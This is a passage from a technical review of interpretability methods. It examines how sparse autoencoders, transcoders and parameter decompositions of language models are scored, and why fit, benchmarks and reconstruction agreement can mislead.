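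The result is very different when the variance is evenly spread. With 768 independent directions of equal variance, even 16,384 clusters can explain at most 2.5%. Naming one of 16,384 clusters takes 14 bits, and information theory limits what 14 bits can convey about 768 bell-curve variables:

maximum variance explained = 1 − 2^(−2 × 14/768) ≈ 0.025

A clustering score can therefore be 98% or 2.5% on data that contain no concepts, depending only on how the variance is spread, and it will be high where PC1 is dominant. To judge a score such as 85%, a researcher would need to run clustering on the same activations, or train the same SAE on random data with the same covariance. If either baseline scores close to 85%, the original score is little evidence that the SAE has found concepts.

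In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) randomised the model instead, using a copy of BiomedParse with random weights as a control. BiomedParse is a vision model that specialises in medical images. The researchers trained Matryoshka SAEs on its outputs, and on those of the general-purpose model DINOv3, for 909,873 CT and MRI images.

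They then tested how well the SAE latents could identify anatomy. They measured this by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is chance). Each range for variance explained covers 32 SAE configurations:

| Vision model | Variance explained by the SAEs | AUC from the SAE latents |
|---|---|---|
| BiomedParse | 89–94% | about 0.82 (best) |
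| DINOv3 | 65–84% | about 0.85 (best) |
| BiomedParse, random weights | 59–92% | 0.61–0.65 |

Without an SAE, the outputs of the two trained models had AUCs of 0.907 and 0.912. An SAE can reconstruct the output of an untrained network well even though the SAE's latents are of little use for recognising anatomy. DINOv3 also had a poorer fit than BiomedParse but a higher AUC.

Here the task test did detect that something was missing. But this comparison is between models, and an SAE can't supply information that its input lacks. The comparison shows that fit is a poor way to judge whether a set of activations is informative, but not that fit would choose the wrong SAE for a given set of activations, as it did with Matryoshka and BatchTopK.

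### How reliable are the benchmarks?

A small difference in a benchmark score can come from chance. Chanin audited six SAEBench measures in three ways. He first evaluated the same published SAE five times with different random seeds, which affect details such as the choice of examples and the training of the classifiers. Any variation between these scores is noise in the benchmark.

From this he calculated the smallest difference between two SAEs that a researcher should trust after evaluating each one once. If single scores have a standard deviation of s, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of √2 × s. With s estimated from only five runs, a 95% test requires a difference 2.78 times as large as that:

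minimum reliable difference = 2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93 s

Chanin also followed SAEs through training to see whether a measure could distinguish them. Four of them, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs with an L0 of 50 or 100, were deliberately different. He divided the spread between the SAEs' average scores by the fluctuation in scores from one checkpoint to the next. A ratio of 1 means the differences between SAEs are no larger than the fluctuations.

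| Measure | Minimum reliable difference | Spread between SAEs / fluctuation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | – | 14.2 |
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.004 | 5.4–6.6 (1 to 16 latents) |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.035 | 4.2 |
| SCR, ten latents removed | 0.031 | 3.5–3.9 (2 to 20 removed) |
| RAVEL | 0.004 | 2.6 |
| Labelling | 0.016 | 1.8 |

The sae-probes measure is a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five, which helps make it more precise. By the standard for one-latent sparse probing, the gap of 0.03 between the fully trained SAE and the frozen decoder is too small to trust from one evaluation of each. The gap also wasn't significant in Korznikov and colleagues' own test, which used three seeds.

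SCR and TPP had a more basic problem. They sometimes fell during training, which, taken at face value, would mean that training made the SAEs worse. TPP fell for all four SAEs when the benchmark removed 50 or more latents, and SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs even at the standard setting of ten latents.

In the third part of the audit, Chanin used synthetic data from SynthSAEBench to compare the benchmark scores of 35 SAEs with how closely their directions matched the true features. He used rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put the SAEs in the same order, −1 when the orders are opposite and around 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation for sparse probing with 16 latents was between 0.49 and 0.87 on tasks involving features the SAEs had room to learn. For TPP at its standard setting, it was −0.03. For SCR, it was 0.65 with ten latents removed but −0.64 with 500.

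Chanin also built a perfect SAE from the true features, and it scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. He recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP. He couldn't test labelling or RAVEL this way, since synthetic data have no text to describe and no language model to edit.

The audit weakens part of SAEBench's evidence against choosing by fit, because SCR and TPP are two of the five measures on which Matryoshka SAEs did best. The evidence from the other three remains, and Matryoshka SAEs also had the best recovery on synthetic data.

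The audit also doesn't show that researchers should go back to choosing SAEs by mean squared error. A measure can distinguish SAEs very consistently and still rank them in the wrong order, as fit did with Matching Pursuit SAEs on the same synthetic data.

### When the measures disagree

Chanin also trained four similar Matryoshka SAEs that differed only in the number of smaller dictionaries sampled at each training step, using three seeds for each version. For only seven of 34 measures, more than a fifth of the variation in scores came from the version rather than the seed or the checkpoint. The seven were three reconstruction scores, the share of latents that ever fire, RAVEL, and sae-probes with one latent and with five. The four versions ranked in the same order by mean squared error with all three seeds.

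The measures agreed moderately when the SAEs were very different, with pairs of measures having an average rank correlation of 0.44. For the four similar SAEs, the average was only 0.08. Even sparse probing with one latent and sparse probing with ten latents had a correlation of −0.4. Many of the measures are variants of one another, such as SCR with different numbers of latents removed, so the 0.44 may overstate how much independent tests agree. Both averages are also imprecise because each group had only four SAEs.

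Low agreement could mean that the measures capture different qualities or mostly capture noise. For the similar SAEs, noise explains much of it, because most of the measures couldn't reliably distinguish the versions. Adding more benchmarks of the same kind would not settle a close choice, and a researcher who tries enough of them will probably find one that favours the new method.

### Reading a small gain

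Suppose a new training method raises variance explained from 85.0% to 85.5%, with the same activations and L0. The gain is probably real, because reconstruction error ranked even similar SAEs consistently. For a linear readout from the full reconstruction, it lowers the upper bound on the error by about 3%, since the unexplained share falls from 15.0% to 14.5%. But it gives little reason to expect better individual latents, because switching from BatchTopK to Matryoshka lowered the fit but improved probing.

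If the method instead raises one-latent sparse probing from 0.72 to 0.73, the gain is less than a third of the minimum reliable difference, and evaluating the same two SAEs again could reverse it. The same gain on sae-probes would be more than twice that benchmark's minimum. It would show that one trained SAE beats the other on those datasets, but another training run might not repeat the result. Among the four similar SAEs, the version accounted for 27% of the variation in one-latent sae-probes scores, the seed for 8% and the checkpoint for 65%. To attribute the gain to the method, a researcher would have to train each version several times and average over checkpoints.

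Korznikov and colleagues recommend training the three frozen SAEs alongside any new design and comparing the gaps on each measure separately. The gaps also help in judging the size of an improvement. On one-latent probing, the fully trained SAE scored 0.083 higher than the frozen-encoder SAE, so a gain of 0.01 is about an eighth of the benefit of training the encoder.

A researcher who needs to detect one concept can measure each SAE's accuracy on that concept directly. An average over 113 datasets could rise while accuracy on that concept falls.

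## Putting the decomposition back into the model: effects on its predictions

SAEBench's own fit score comes from splicing. The researcher runs the model up to the SAE's layer, replaces each activation x with its reconstruction x̂, runs the remaining layers, and measures how much the predictions change. The researcher doesn't have to pick a concept to test, because the later layers respond to whatever they normally respond to.

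### How to score a splice

The simplest score is the rise in cross-entropy, the average of −ln(probability) over the tokens that actually came next. It depends only on the probability of the correct token, so it can miss large changes in the probabilities of other tokens. For example, if the original model gives 50% to the correct token, 40% to a second and 10% to a third, and the spliced model swaps the last two probabilities, the cross-entropy stays the same.

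KL divergence compares the whole distribution:

KL = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the original model's probability for token i, and qᵢ is the spliced model's. In the example the KL divergence is 0.42. It would be zero only if both models gave every token the same probability.

Many papers convert the rise in cross-entropy into a percentage called loss recovered. It compares the splice with a much cruder change, usually setting the whole activation to zero:

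loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with splice) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

If a model's loss is 3.0, and it rises to 3.3 with the decomposition spliced in and to 12 with zeros in its place, the splice recovers 8.7/9, or 96.7%, of the loss. But perplexity, the exponential of the loss, rises by 35%, from 20.1 to 27.1. The original model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among about 20 equally likely tokens, and the spliced model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among about 27.

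The 96.7% is high because zeroing the residual stream removes everything the earlier layers computed, and almost any reconstruction does better. Zeroing the output of a single feed-forward layer raises the loss less. If it raised the loss only to 3.6, the same spliced loss of 3.3 would count as 50% recovered, so the percentage is hard to interpret without the three losses used to compute it.

Replacing activations with an SAE's reconstructions can also lower cross-entropy. *ScopeSAE* (2026) calls this a "reconstruction-better-than-original effect" and attributes it to the SAE suppressing a part of the activation that doesn't help prediction. The SAE has still changed the model's predictions, so their KL divergence from the original predictions would be above zero even though cross-entropy improved.

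Splicing addresses one of the weaknesses of variance explained. For a small residual r, the KL divergence is approximately

KL ≈ ½ rᵀ F r

where the matrix F describes how strongly the predictions respond to a change in each direction. Squared error is rᵀr, which treats all directions alike. In the two-number example, decomposition A has an average squared error of 1, all of it in b, and B has an average squared error of 4.95, all of it in a. If F has one entry for each number, F_a and F_b, and no cross terms, the average KL divergence is about ½ × 1 × F_b for A and ½ × 4.95 × F_a for B. A therefore does more damage than B whenever F_b is more than 4.95 times F_a. The model's own use of the activation now sets the weights.

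Splicing does not fix the other weakness, because it uses only the sum x̂. Two dictionaries that produce the same sum get the same score, however different their latents are. For example, the cancelling pair of latents that reconstructs (1, 0) exactly would score the same as the single correct latent.

### Are SAE errors worse than random errors?

In 2024 Wes Gurnee tested whether squared error reliably indicates how much replacing an activation changes the model's predictions. For each activation x in GPT-2 Small, he measured the distance to the SAE's reconstruction x̂, then picked a random point at the same distance from x, so that both replacements had the same squared error. In the residual stream, substituting the reconstruction changed the predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much as substituting the random point.

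Gurnee ruled out two simple causes. SAE reconstructions tend to be slightly too short, but shortening the original activations by the same amount had almost no effect. The gap also persisted when he replaced only one token's activation, so it didn't come from errors building up over a text. He suggested instead that the L1 penalty might make SAEs drop features that are active most of the time, that some features might not be linear, that the SAEs might need more training, that GPT-2 might be unusual, or that the random errors might be a poor comparison.

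To illustrate the last explanation, suppose activations have 1,000 dimensions but vary in only 500 of them, and the model ignores the rest. A random error has half of its squared length in the ignored dimensions. The SAE's error lies almost entirely in the other 500, because both the activations and the learned directions lie there. By the formula above, the SAE's error would then cause about twice the KL divergence of a random error of the same length, even if nothing were wrong with the SAE.

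Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, tested this with more realistic random errors. They drew two random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations and moved x in the direction of the difference between them. They also tried the difference between two real activations. (An earlier baseline had moved x towards another activation. That partly subtracts x itself, which changes the predictions more and makes an SAE look better than it should.)

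Lee and Heimersheim confirmed Gurnee's result for errors spread evenly over all directions. With the realistic errors, most of the gap closed, and at layer 6 it nearly disappeared for SAEs with a range of L0 values. Results at other layers differed considerably. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) also found that GPT-2 is more sensitive to changes towards real activations than to changes in random directions, which fits the same explanation.

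This is only modestly good news for SAEs. Their errors harm the model's predictions about as much as a random mixture of directions that the model uses. An SAE that missed only the parts unimportant to the model should have less harmful errors.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, later split the errors themselves. They looked for the linear map that best predicts the residual r from the activation x, and called the predictable part linear error and the rest nonlinear error. If an SAE hasn't learned some features, their missing contributions should be roughly linear in x, so one would expect to find them in the linear error.

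Across SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, the linear map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance of the error. The squared length of the error was more predictable, with 70–95% of its variance explained for most SAEs. In the middle layers, wider SAEs with the same L0 had less linear error but about the same amount of nonlinear error. A more powerful encoder hardly reduced the nonlinear error either. When Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part of the error, the one for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its latents were harder to interpret. The nonlinear part therefore probably contains fewer undiscovered features than the linear part.

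An experiment on one layer of Gemma 2 9B tested how much the linear and nonlinear parts of the SAE's error each harm the model's predictions, by adding one part back to the reconstruction and splicing the result into the model. Each part caused damage roughly in proportion to its size, with perhaps slightly more from the linear part. So squared error was a reasonable guide to the damage from each part, although the two seem to have different causes. If the nonlinear error stays constant as SAEs get wider, widening them may not reduce the damage below a certain level.

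### Similar fit, different damage

The relation between error and damage can differ between parts of a model. Each block of a transformer has an attention sublayer, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward sublayer, or MLP, which processes each token separately. Both add their outputs to the residual stream.

*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained SAEs at all three places in two Qwen3 models. In Qwen3-1.7B, the SAEs explained a substantial share of the variance almost everywhere, but those on attention outputs preserved the model's performance less well than the others. In Qwen3-4B, the SAEs on MLP outputs in the middle layers explained notably less variance than those on attention outputs, but MLP SAEs preserved performance better overall.

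He and colleagues suggest that attention outputs depend more on interactions between tokens, so errors in them do more harm. It may also matter that variance explained is a ratio, so the same unexplained 10% is a larger absolute error where the activations vary more. He and colleagues plotted the scores layer by layer and didn't match SAEs on variance explained, so their results don't show how a given level of variance explained translates into effects on predictions at each location. They do show that one can't rank SAEs from different places in a model by variance explained alone.

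In a comparison from the same study that doesn't mix sites, raising the target L0 from 80 to 160 hardly changed the average variance explained but generally improved the spliced model's text predictions. Two SAEs with similar variance explained can therefore harm the model's predictions by different amounts.

Fit and damage to the model's predictions can even move in opposite directions. A model's layers carry much of the same information forward, so SAEs trained on several layers learn it repeatedly. In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) predicted each selected layer linearly from the previous selected one and trained the SAE only on what the prediction missed. To reconstruct a layer, they added the SAE's output to a prediction from the previous selected layer's reconstruction.

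On four layers of Pythia-1.4B, these SAEs explained 78.0–86.4% of the variance, while ordinary SAEs explained 82.3–90.2%. The ordinary SAEs fit better at every sparsity level. Poduval and colleagues then spliced all four layers at once, in two ways.

In the first, each SAE received the activation from an untouched run of the model. The new SAEs gave better predictions than the ordinary ones at every sparsity level. With 320 active latents per layer, the loss was 2.398, compared with 2.260 for the original model, a rise in perplexity of about 15%.

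In the second test, later SAEs received activations that the earlier splices had already altered, as they would if a researcher edited several layers together. Here the new SAEs did better only with 160 or 320 active latents, and the ordinary ones were better when very few latents were active. So which SAE best preserves the model depends on the test. The comparison also isn't quite equal, because each later reconstruction in the new method uses the latents of the earlier layers as well as its own.

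Adding up the damage from single layers also failed to predict the joint damage. With ordinary SAEs, the joint damage was far below that sum, especially when few latents were active. One likely reason is that the SAEs lose some of the same information, so the sum counts that loss more than once.

### Training on the model's output

End-to-end SAEs are trained directly to preserve the model's predictions. They minimise the KL divergence between the predictions of the original and spliced models instead of the squared error. One variant also penalises errors in the activations of later layers. Lee and Heimersheim compared both versions with ordinary SAEs on layer 6 of GPT-2 Small.

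The end-to-end SAEs preserve more of the model's performance at a given L0, but their squared error is much larger because the loss only penalizes errors that affect the predictions. This makes x̂ a poor substitute for x in any other use. In the two-number example, if the predictions didn't depend on b, an end-to-end SAE could discard b.

The errors are also harmless only up to a certain size. Lee and Heimersheim stretched each SAE's error vector to greater lengths. For end-to-end SAEs, the KL divergence stayed low until a length of around 50, then rose sharply. For comparison, two real activations at this layer are about 82 apart on average. For ordinary SAEs, the curve stayed close to that of the realistic random errors. End-to-end training seems to find directions in which moderate errors have little effect on the model's output, but the same errors may have more effect after an edit elsewhere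 in the model.

Lee and Heimersheim added latent directions to activations and found that, at an L0 of about 30, latents from the plain end-to-end SAE changed the predictions least, though one might expect them to have more influence on the output. They suspect that this SAE's directions are spread too evenly over the space. Comparing at equal L0 may be unfair to it, though, since it needs fewer latents to reach the same performance.

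The spliced model can match the original model's predictions through different computations in the later layers, so a low KL divergence doesn't show whether the two models reach their answers in the same way. Some researchers therefore penalise errors in those layers too.

Transcoders, which are sparse substitutes for a layer, involve the same choice of training target. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained some transcoders on the outputs of individual layers and others on the model's predictions. Those trained on predictions overfitted to that objective, and their latents were less coherent than the parts the team obtained by decomposing the model's weights. The latents of transcoders trained on layer outputs were about as coherent as the weight-based parts. The team measured coherence by having a judge model pick out the one passage in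 a set that didn't activate the latent.

A compromise is to train on both targets. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) uses a loss that combines each layer's unexplained variance with the KL divergence of the whole model. The paper evaluates the two separately, as "reconstruction" and "replacement", and shows that they can diverge.

### Decomposing the weights

An SAE approximates what a layer produces, but the model's weights do the computing. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the weights of a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, builds on *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. It writes each weight matrix W as a sum of very simple matrices, called subcomponents:

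W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ

Subcomponent c takes the dot product of the input activation x with v_c and outputs u_c scaled by the result. There can be more subcomponents than W has rows or columns, which lets the method separate mechanisms stored in superposition. The subcomponents and a remainder matrix, which training keeps small, add up exactly to W.

Bushnaq and colleagues split 24 matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, about 10,000 of which ended up in use. They hoped that each token would need only a few. To find out which, they trained a second network to estimate a causal importance g between 0 and 1 for every subcomponent on every token. The value is 0 if one can remove all or part of the subcomponent without changing the output, and 1 if one can't. Training also pushed these values down, and on average only 205 subcomponents per token had an importance above zero.

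To check the estimates, they run the model with altered weights:

W′ = Σ m_c u_c v_cᵀ, where g_c ≤ m_c ≤ 1

The number m_c is the mask. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 must stay fully on, while one with an importance of 0 can have any strength from 0 to 1. If the importance estimates are right, every permitted choice of masks should leave the predictions nearly unchanged. Testing every choice is impossible, so training uses random masks and masks optimised to change the predictions as much as possible.

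Switching off all the unimportant subcomponents at once can miss contributions that cancel. Suppose two subcomponents contribute +5 and −5 to the same output. Switching off both changes nothing, so an importance of 0 for each would pass this test. Independent random masks leave 5 × (m₁ − m₂), which is typically about 2 in size, and masks of 1 and 0 leave 5. Testing combinations therefore catches the kind of cancellation that made ablation rankings unstable in SAEs.

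### What each mask tests

The same decomposition gets very different scores depending on the masks. These are the results without the remainder matrices:

| Masks | Cross-entropy | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents on | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random strengths within the permitted range | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| On if importance is above 0, otherwise off | 2.94 | 11.8% |
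| On if importance is above 0.1, otherwise off | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Strength equal to importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| On if importance is above 0.5, otherwise off | 3.02 | 8.0% |

A score of 8.0% means that the decomposed model predicts text only as well as the original model did after 8.0% of its training compute. The percentages don't measure variance explained or the share of the weights that the decomposition captures. Because models improve quickly at first and slowly later, a rise in loss of just 0.01 lowers the score by 17.6 percentage points.

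This scale gives much lower scores than loss recovered. The increase in loss from 2.71 to 3.02 is about the same size as the increase from 3.0 to 3.3 in the earlier example, where the splice "recovered" 96.7%. Bushnaq and colleagues cite 10% for OpenAI's SAE with 16 million latents, which replaced one layer of GPT-4. They replaced the weights throughout their own model and got 8–27% with masks, but they caution that such comparisons assume the models used their training compute with similar efficiency. The models also differ enormously in size.

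With all subcomponents on, the test checks only whether they add up to the original weights. Singular value decomposition, a standard method from linear algebra, writes any matrix exactly as a sum of such simple matrices. It would therefore score 2.71, better than the 2.72 in the table, even with no evidence that its parts correspond to separate mechanisms. So although 82.4% is the decomposition's best score, it is the least informative about whether the decomposition found the right parts.

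Switching subcomponents fully on or off tests whether the selected ones are enough on their own. With the threshold at 0, only about 205 subcomponents per token stay on, and the loss rises to 2.94. The thresholds of 0.1 and 0.5 also switch off subcomponents that the second network rated as partly necessary, so they are stricter tests than the method is meant to pass. Raising the threshold to 0.1 makes almost no difference, which suggests that subcomponents with very low importance contribute little.

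Random masks test whether the unimportant subcomponents are harmless in typical combinations. They give a lower loss, 2.84, but they also test something different. An unimportant subcomponent is on at half strength on average, which keeps the altered weights closer to the original ones, but it has to be harmless at many strengths and alongside many combinations of other subcomponents.

The hardest test lets an optimiser search for the worst permitted masks. The damage depends on how long it searches:

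| Optimisation steps | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

After 20 steps, the model still wrote text that made some sense. By 160 steps, its predictions bore little resemblance to the original model's, and Bushnaq and colleagues say the decomposition isn't robust at that point.

They also argue that complete robustness isn't necessarily desirable. A rough calculation suggests one reason. Suppose 9,800 unimportant subcomponents each push some output up or down by 0.01, half of them in each direction. Random masks would typically shift the output by about 0.3, but an optimiser that switched on only the ones pushing upwards would shift it by 49. Effects too small to matter in any ordinary run can add up to a large error, so a bad score after a long search doesn't prove that the importance estimates are wrong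 in a way researchers would care about. Researchers have to judge how many search steps a good decomposition should survive, because the fit score doesn't determine that number.

Bushnaq and colleagues call reconstruction quality a "necessary (though not sufficient) condition" for a decomposition to be mechanistically faithful. If the parts identified as important can't reproduce the model's behaviour, the decomposition has missed something or included something spurious, but it may have divided the computation wrongly even if they can.

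The choice of masks in training also affects which parts the method finds. Suppose a mechanism needs only two subcomponents, but the method splits it into many specialised copies, one for each kind of input. If only the important copy is on, the output is right and the decomposition looks sparse. With random masks, many of the other copies are on too, and the output becomes too large and points in the wrong direction, so the training loss penalises this kind of splitting.

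The results are consistent with this argument. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original number, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, and sparsity and reconstruction remained similar. In the transcoders they trained for comparison, the number of latents in use grew almost in proportion to dictionary size.

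## Replacing layers with transcoders: the right output by the wrong mechanism

A transcoder has the same kind of encoder and decoder as an SAE, but it takes the place of a layer instead of copying its activations. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, train one to predict an MLP's output from its input x, with an L1 penalty on the latents' activations z:

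loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Researchers want transcoders mainly for finding causal paths, which are hard to trace with SAEs. Suppose one SAE latent fires on Polish surnames just before an MLP, and another latent fires just after it. The usual estimate of how much the earlier latent contributes to the later one is the earlier latent's activation times the derivative of the later latent with respect to it. That derivative runs through all the MLP's neurons and changes from input to input, so a result for one sentence may not hold for the next. For transcoder latents in two different layers, the direct contribution is much simpler:

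contribution = activation of the earlier latent × (its decoder direction · the later latent's encoder direction)

Only the activation depends on the input. The dot product stays the same for every text.

### From transcoders to attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built on this with cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). A CLT latent reads from the residual stream at one layer, but it can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and of every later layer. The reconstruction for layer ℓ therefore adds up contributions from all layers k up to ℓ:

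ŷ_ℓ = Σ W_dec(k→ℓ) a_k

An attribution graph shows how latents led to the model's answer on one prompt. Its nodes include the prompt's tokens, the active latents and the candidate next tokens. Each edge is a contribution like the one above. For example, the model continues the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph for this prompt runs from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through latents for the individual letters to latents that promote "DAG". Here the derived quantity is a claim about which step caused which.

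Ameisen and colleagues freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the original run, so that the edges become simple sums. As a result, the graph can't show why the model attended to one token and not another. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops at "Aunt", the graph traces the prediction "Sally" back to the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't show what made the model attend to it.

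They also add back whatever the CLT failed to reconstruct. These corrections appear in the graph as error nodes, which influence other nodes but have no inputs, so a path traced back to one stops there. When Ameisen and colleagues studied a scrambled request for malware, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't find out what had triggered the model's refusal.

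With the frozen parts and the corrections, the substitute model reproduces the original's activations and output exactly on that prompt. This would be true of any CLT. Even one that always returned zero would match, with the error nodes supplying everything. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, contrasts this with the result when CLT reconstructions fully replace the MLPs, where the top prediction agrees with the original's on only about 50% of prompts. (Ameisen and colleagues left out prompts on which the model was at least 80% confident, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher.)

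### Close values, different slopes

An edge is an activation times a slope, and a good match in values doesn't guarantee a good match in slopes. Suppose the original function is f(x) = x and the substitute is

g(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x)

The two never differ by more than 0.01. If x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, g explains 99.985% of the variance of f. But the slope of f is always 1, while the slope of g is

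g′(x) = 1 + 10 cos(1000x)

which ranges from −9 to 11. A change in x of about 0.003 is enough to go from one extreme to the other. For an input close to 1, the contribution (input times slope) is about 1 for f, but for g it can be anything from about −9 to 11.

Real transcoders can get slopes wrong without such rapid wiggles. Suppose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are equal on every training example, and the MLP outputs x₁. A transcoder that outputs x₂ has zero error on those examples, but it attributes the whole result to the wrong input. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that even a CLT with no error on its training data might have learned a fundamentally different function.

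*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, by Stepan Shabalin and Mateusz Piotrowski, compared the Jacobians of real transcoders with those of the MLPs they replace. A layer's Jacobian is the table of derivatives of each output with respect to each input. On one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the two Jacobians was only about 0.3. Even after the best rescaling, the transcoder's Jacobian would account for only about 9% (0.3²) of the sum of the squared entries in the MLP's.

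Almost all of this similarity came from latents that each closely match a single MLP neuron. The other latents alone reached only about 0.05. The neuron-like latents can also strongly affect the model's behaviour. When Shabalin and Piotrowski removed the contributions of a group of them in Llama-3.1-8B, the model's accuracy on addition fell from 94.3% to 30.6%.

They also kept only the most active neurons in each layer and trained a small linear correction on top. These pruned neurons reconstructed the MLP outputs less well than transcoders did, but kept the model's predictions closer to the original. The comparison somewhat favours the neurons, because the correction was trained with a penalty for changing the predictions.

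### A transcoder that memorises

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows how training can lead to the wrong mechanism even when the right one is available. The original layer computes the absolute value of each input separately, using two neurons per input:

y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

Each input is zero most of the time and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1. Trained on such data, a transcoder learns almost exactly these neurons. Olah then made one data point recur in about 5% of the training data:

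p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …)

The original layer treats p like any other input, but the transcoder now learned a latent that recognises p and outputs p:

contribution to y = p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

The latents for the first three inputs changed too, so that they no longer fire on p.

Memorising p reduces the sparsity penalty. The original mechanism needs three active latents for p, one for each input, while the memorising latent produces the same output alone. If p makes up 5% of the data, this saves an average of 0.1 active latents per data point. Olah found that memorisation depends on the product of p's frequency and the strength of the sparsity penalty.

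One setting that works is λ = 1 and b = 2. The latent then computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), which is 1 at p, so the output is exactly right. The derivatives are not. In the original layer, each output depends only on its own input, while in the memorising latent each of the three outputs depends on all three inputs:

| At the point p | Slope with respect to x₁ | With respect to x₂ | With respect to x₃ |
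|---|---|---|---|
| First output, original layer | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| First output, memorising latent | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An attribution graph built on this transcoder would claim that x₂ and x₃ helped cause the first output.

Olah's proposed remedy is Jacobian matching, which adds a penalty for the difference between the two tables:

penalty = ‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

Computing full Jacobians would take too much computation, so he multiplies both by random vectors and compares the results, which gives the same penalty on average. In the example above, six entries are wrong by 1, so the penalty is 6 even though the reconstruction error is zero. Training with this penalty removed the memorising latent, but some of the latents for the first three inputs were still slightly wrong.

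Olah presents these results as preliminary and mentions two problems. First, a transcoder may artificially improve its Jacobian, with little loss of sparsity, by learning latents that have large slopes but are barely active. Second, an exact match to the model's Jacobian may be undesirable. If the model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also serve other features, its Jacobian will contain traces of those other features, which a good transcoder should leave out. Some of the gap that Shabalin and Piotrowski measured may therefore be harmless, though nobody knows how much.

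### Two steps turned into one

Olah notes that an ordinary transcoder's mechanism can diverge only so far from the model's, because the transcoder has to predict the model's true activations after every step. If a sorting program had to match another program's memory after each operation, the two would probably be using the same algorithm. Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) weaken this constraint, since a latent in an early layer can predict a later layer's output without using anything the model computed in between.

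*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026), by Georg Lange and colleagues, tests this on a network whose weights they set by hand. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 or −1 and XOR means that the two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

One of e and f is 1 if a and b differ, and one of g and h is 1 if c and d differ. The second layer combines them:

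i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

The result is 1 only if both pairs differ. The answer therefore takes two steps, and removing the second layer's neuron destroys it.

Lange and colleagues trained a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders on all 16 possible inputs. Both reconstructed every output perfectly. The per-layer transcoders learned the two steps, but in the CLT no second-layer latent was ever active. Instead, eight first-layer latents formed a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly. Four of them were for the four input combinations that make the expression true. An attribution graph of this CLT would have no reconstruction error, but it would show the inputs causing the answer in one step.

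The reason again lies in the sparsity penalty. For each latent, Ameisen and colleagues use

penalty = tanh(c × decoder length × activation)

where the decoder length treats the latent's vectors for all layers as one long vector. Suppose a first-layer latent has an activation of 1 and writes a vector of length 1, with c = 1. Its penalty is tanh(1), or 0.76. If it also writes a vector of length 1 to the second layer, the combined length is √2 and the penalty rises to 0.89. The shortcut costs an extra 0.13, while a separate latent in the second layer would cost another 0.76.

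This weakens the common inference from good agreement to a good decomposition. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a transcoder-based substitute for a 0.6-billion-parameter model matched the original on 98.7% of tokens, and takes this as "ruling out decomposition quality" as the reason a type of circuit was absent. Such agreement does make a badly fitted transcoder an unlikely explanation, but in the Boolean network the CLT missed a step despite perfect agreement.

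### Evidence from language models

A language model has no known circuit to compare with, so Lange and colleagues looked for side effects of the shortcut. In GPT-2 Small, a CLT often had more than three times as many active latents in the first layer as in later ones. Per-layer transcoders trained jointly on the same activations had similar numbers in every layer. In attribution graphs for Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the CLT's contributions to the top prediction came from the first two layers, while those of per-layer transcoders built up fairly evenly across layers.

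The two kinds of transcoder also led to different accounts of how Gemma-2-2B completes the MIT software licence, where "sell" follows "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The CLT graph suggested that the model had memorised the phrase, with latents for particular tokens leading almost directly to the answer. In the per-layer graph, a general circuit for lists of present-tense verbs combined with latents that promote words about selling.

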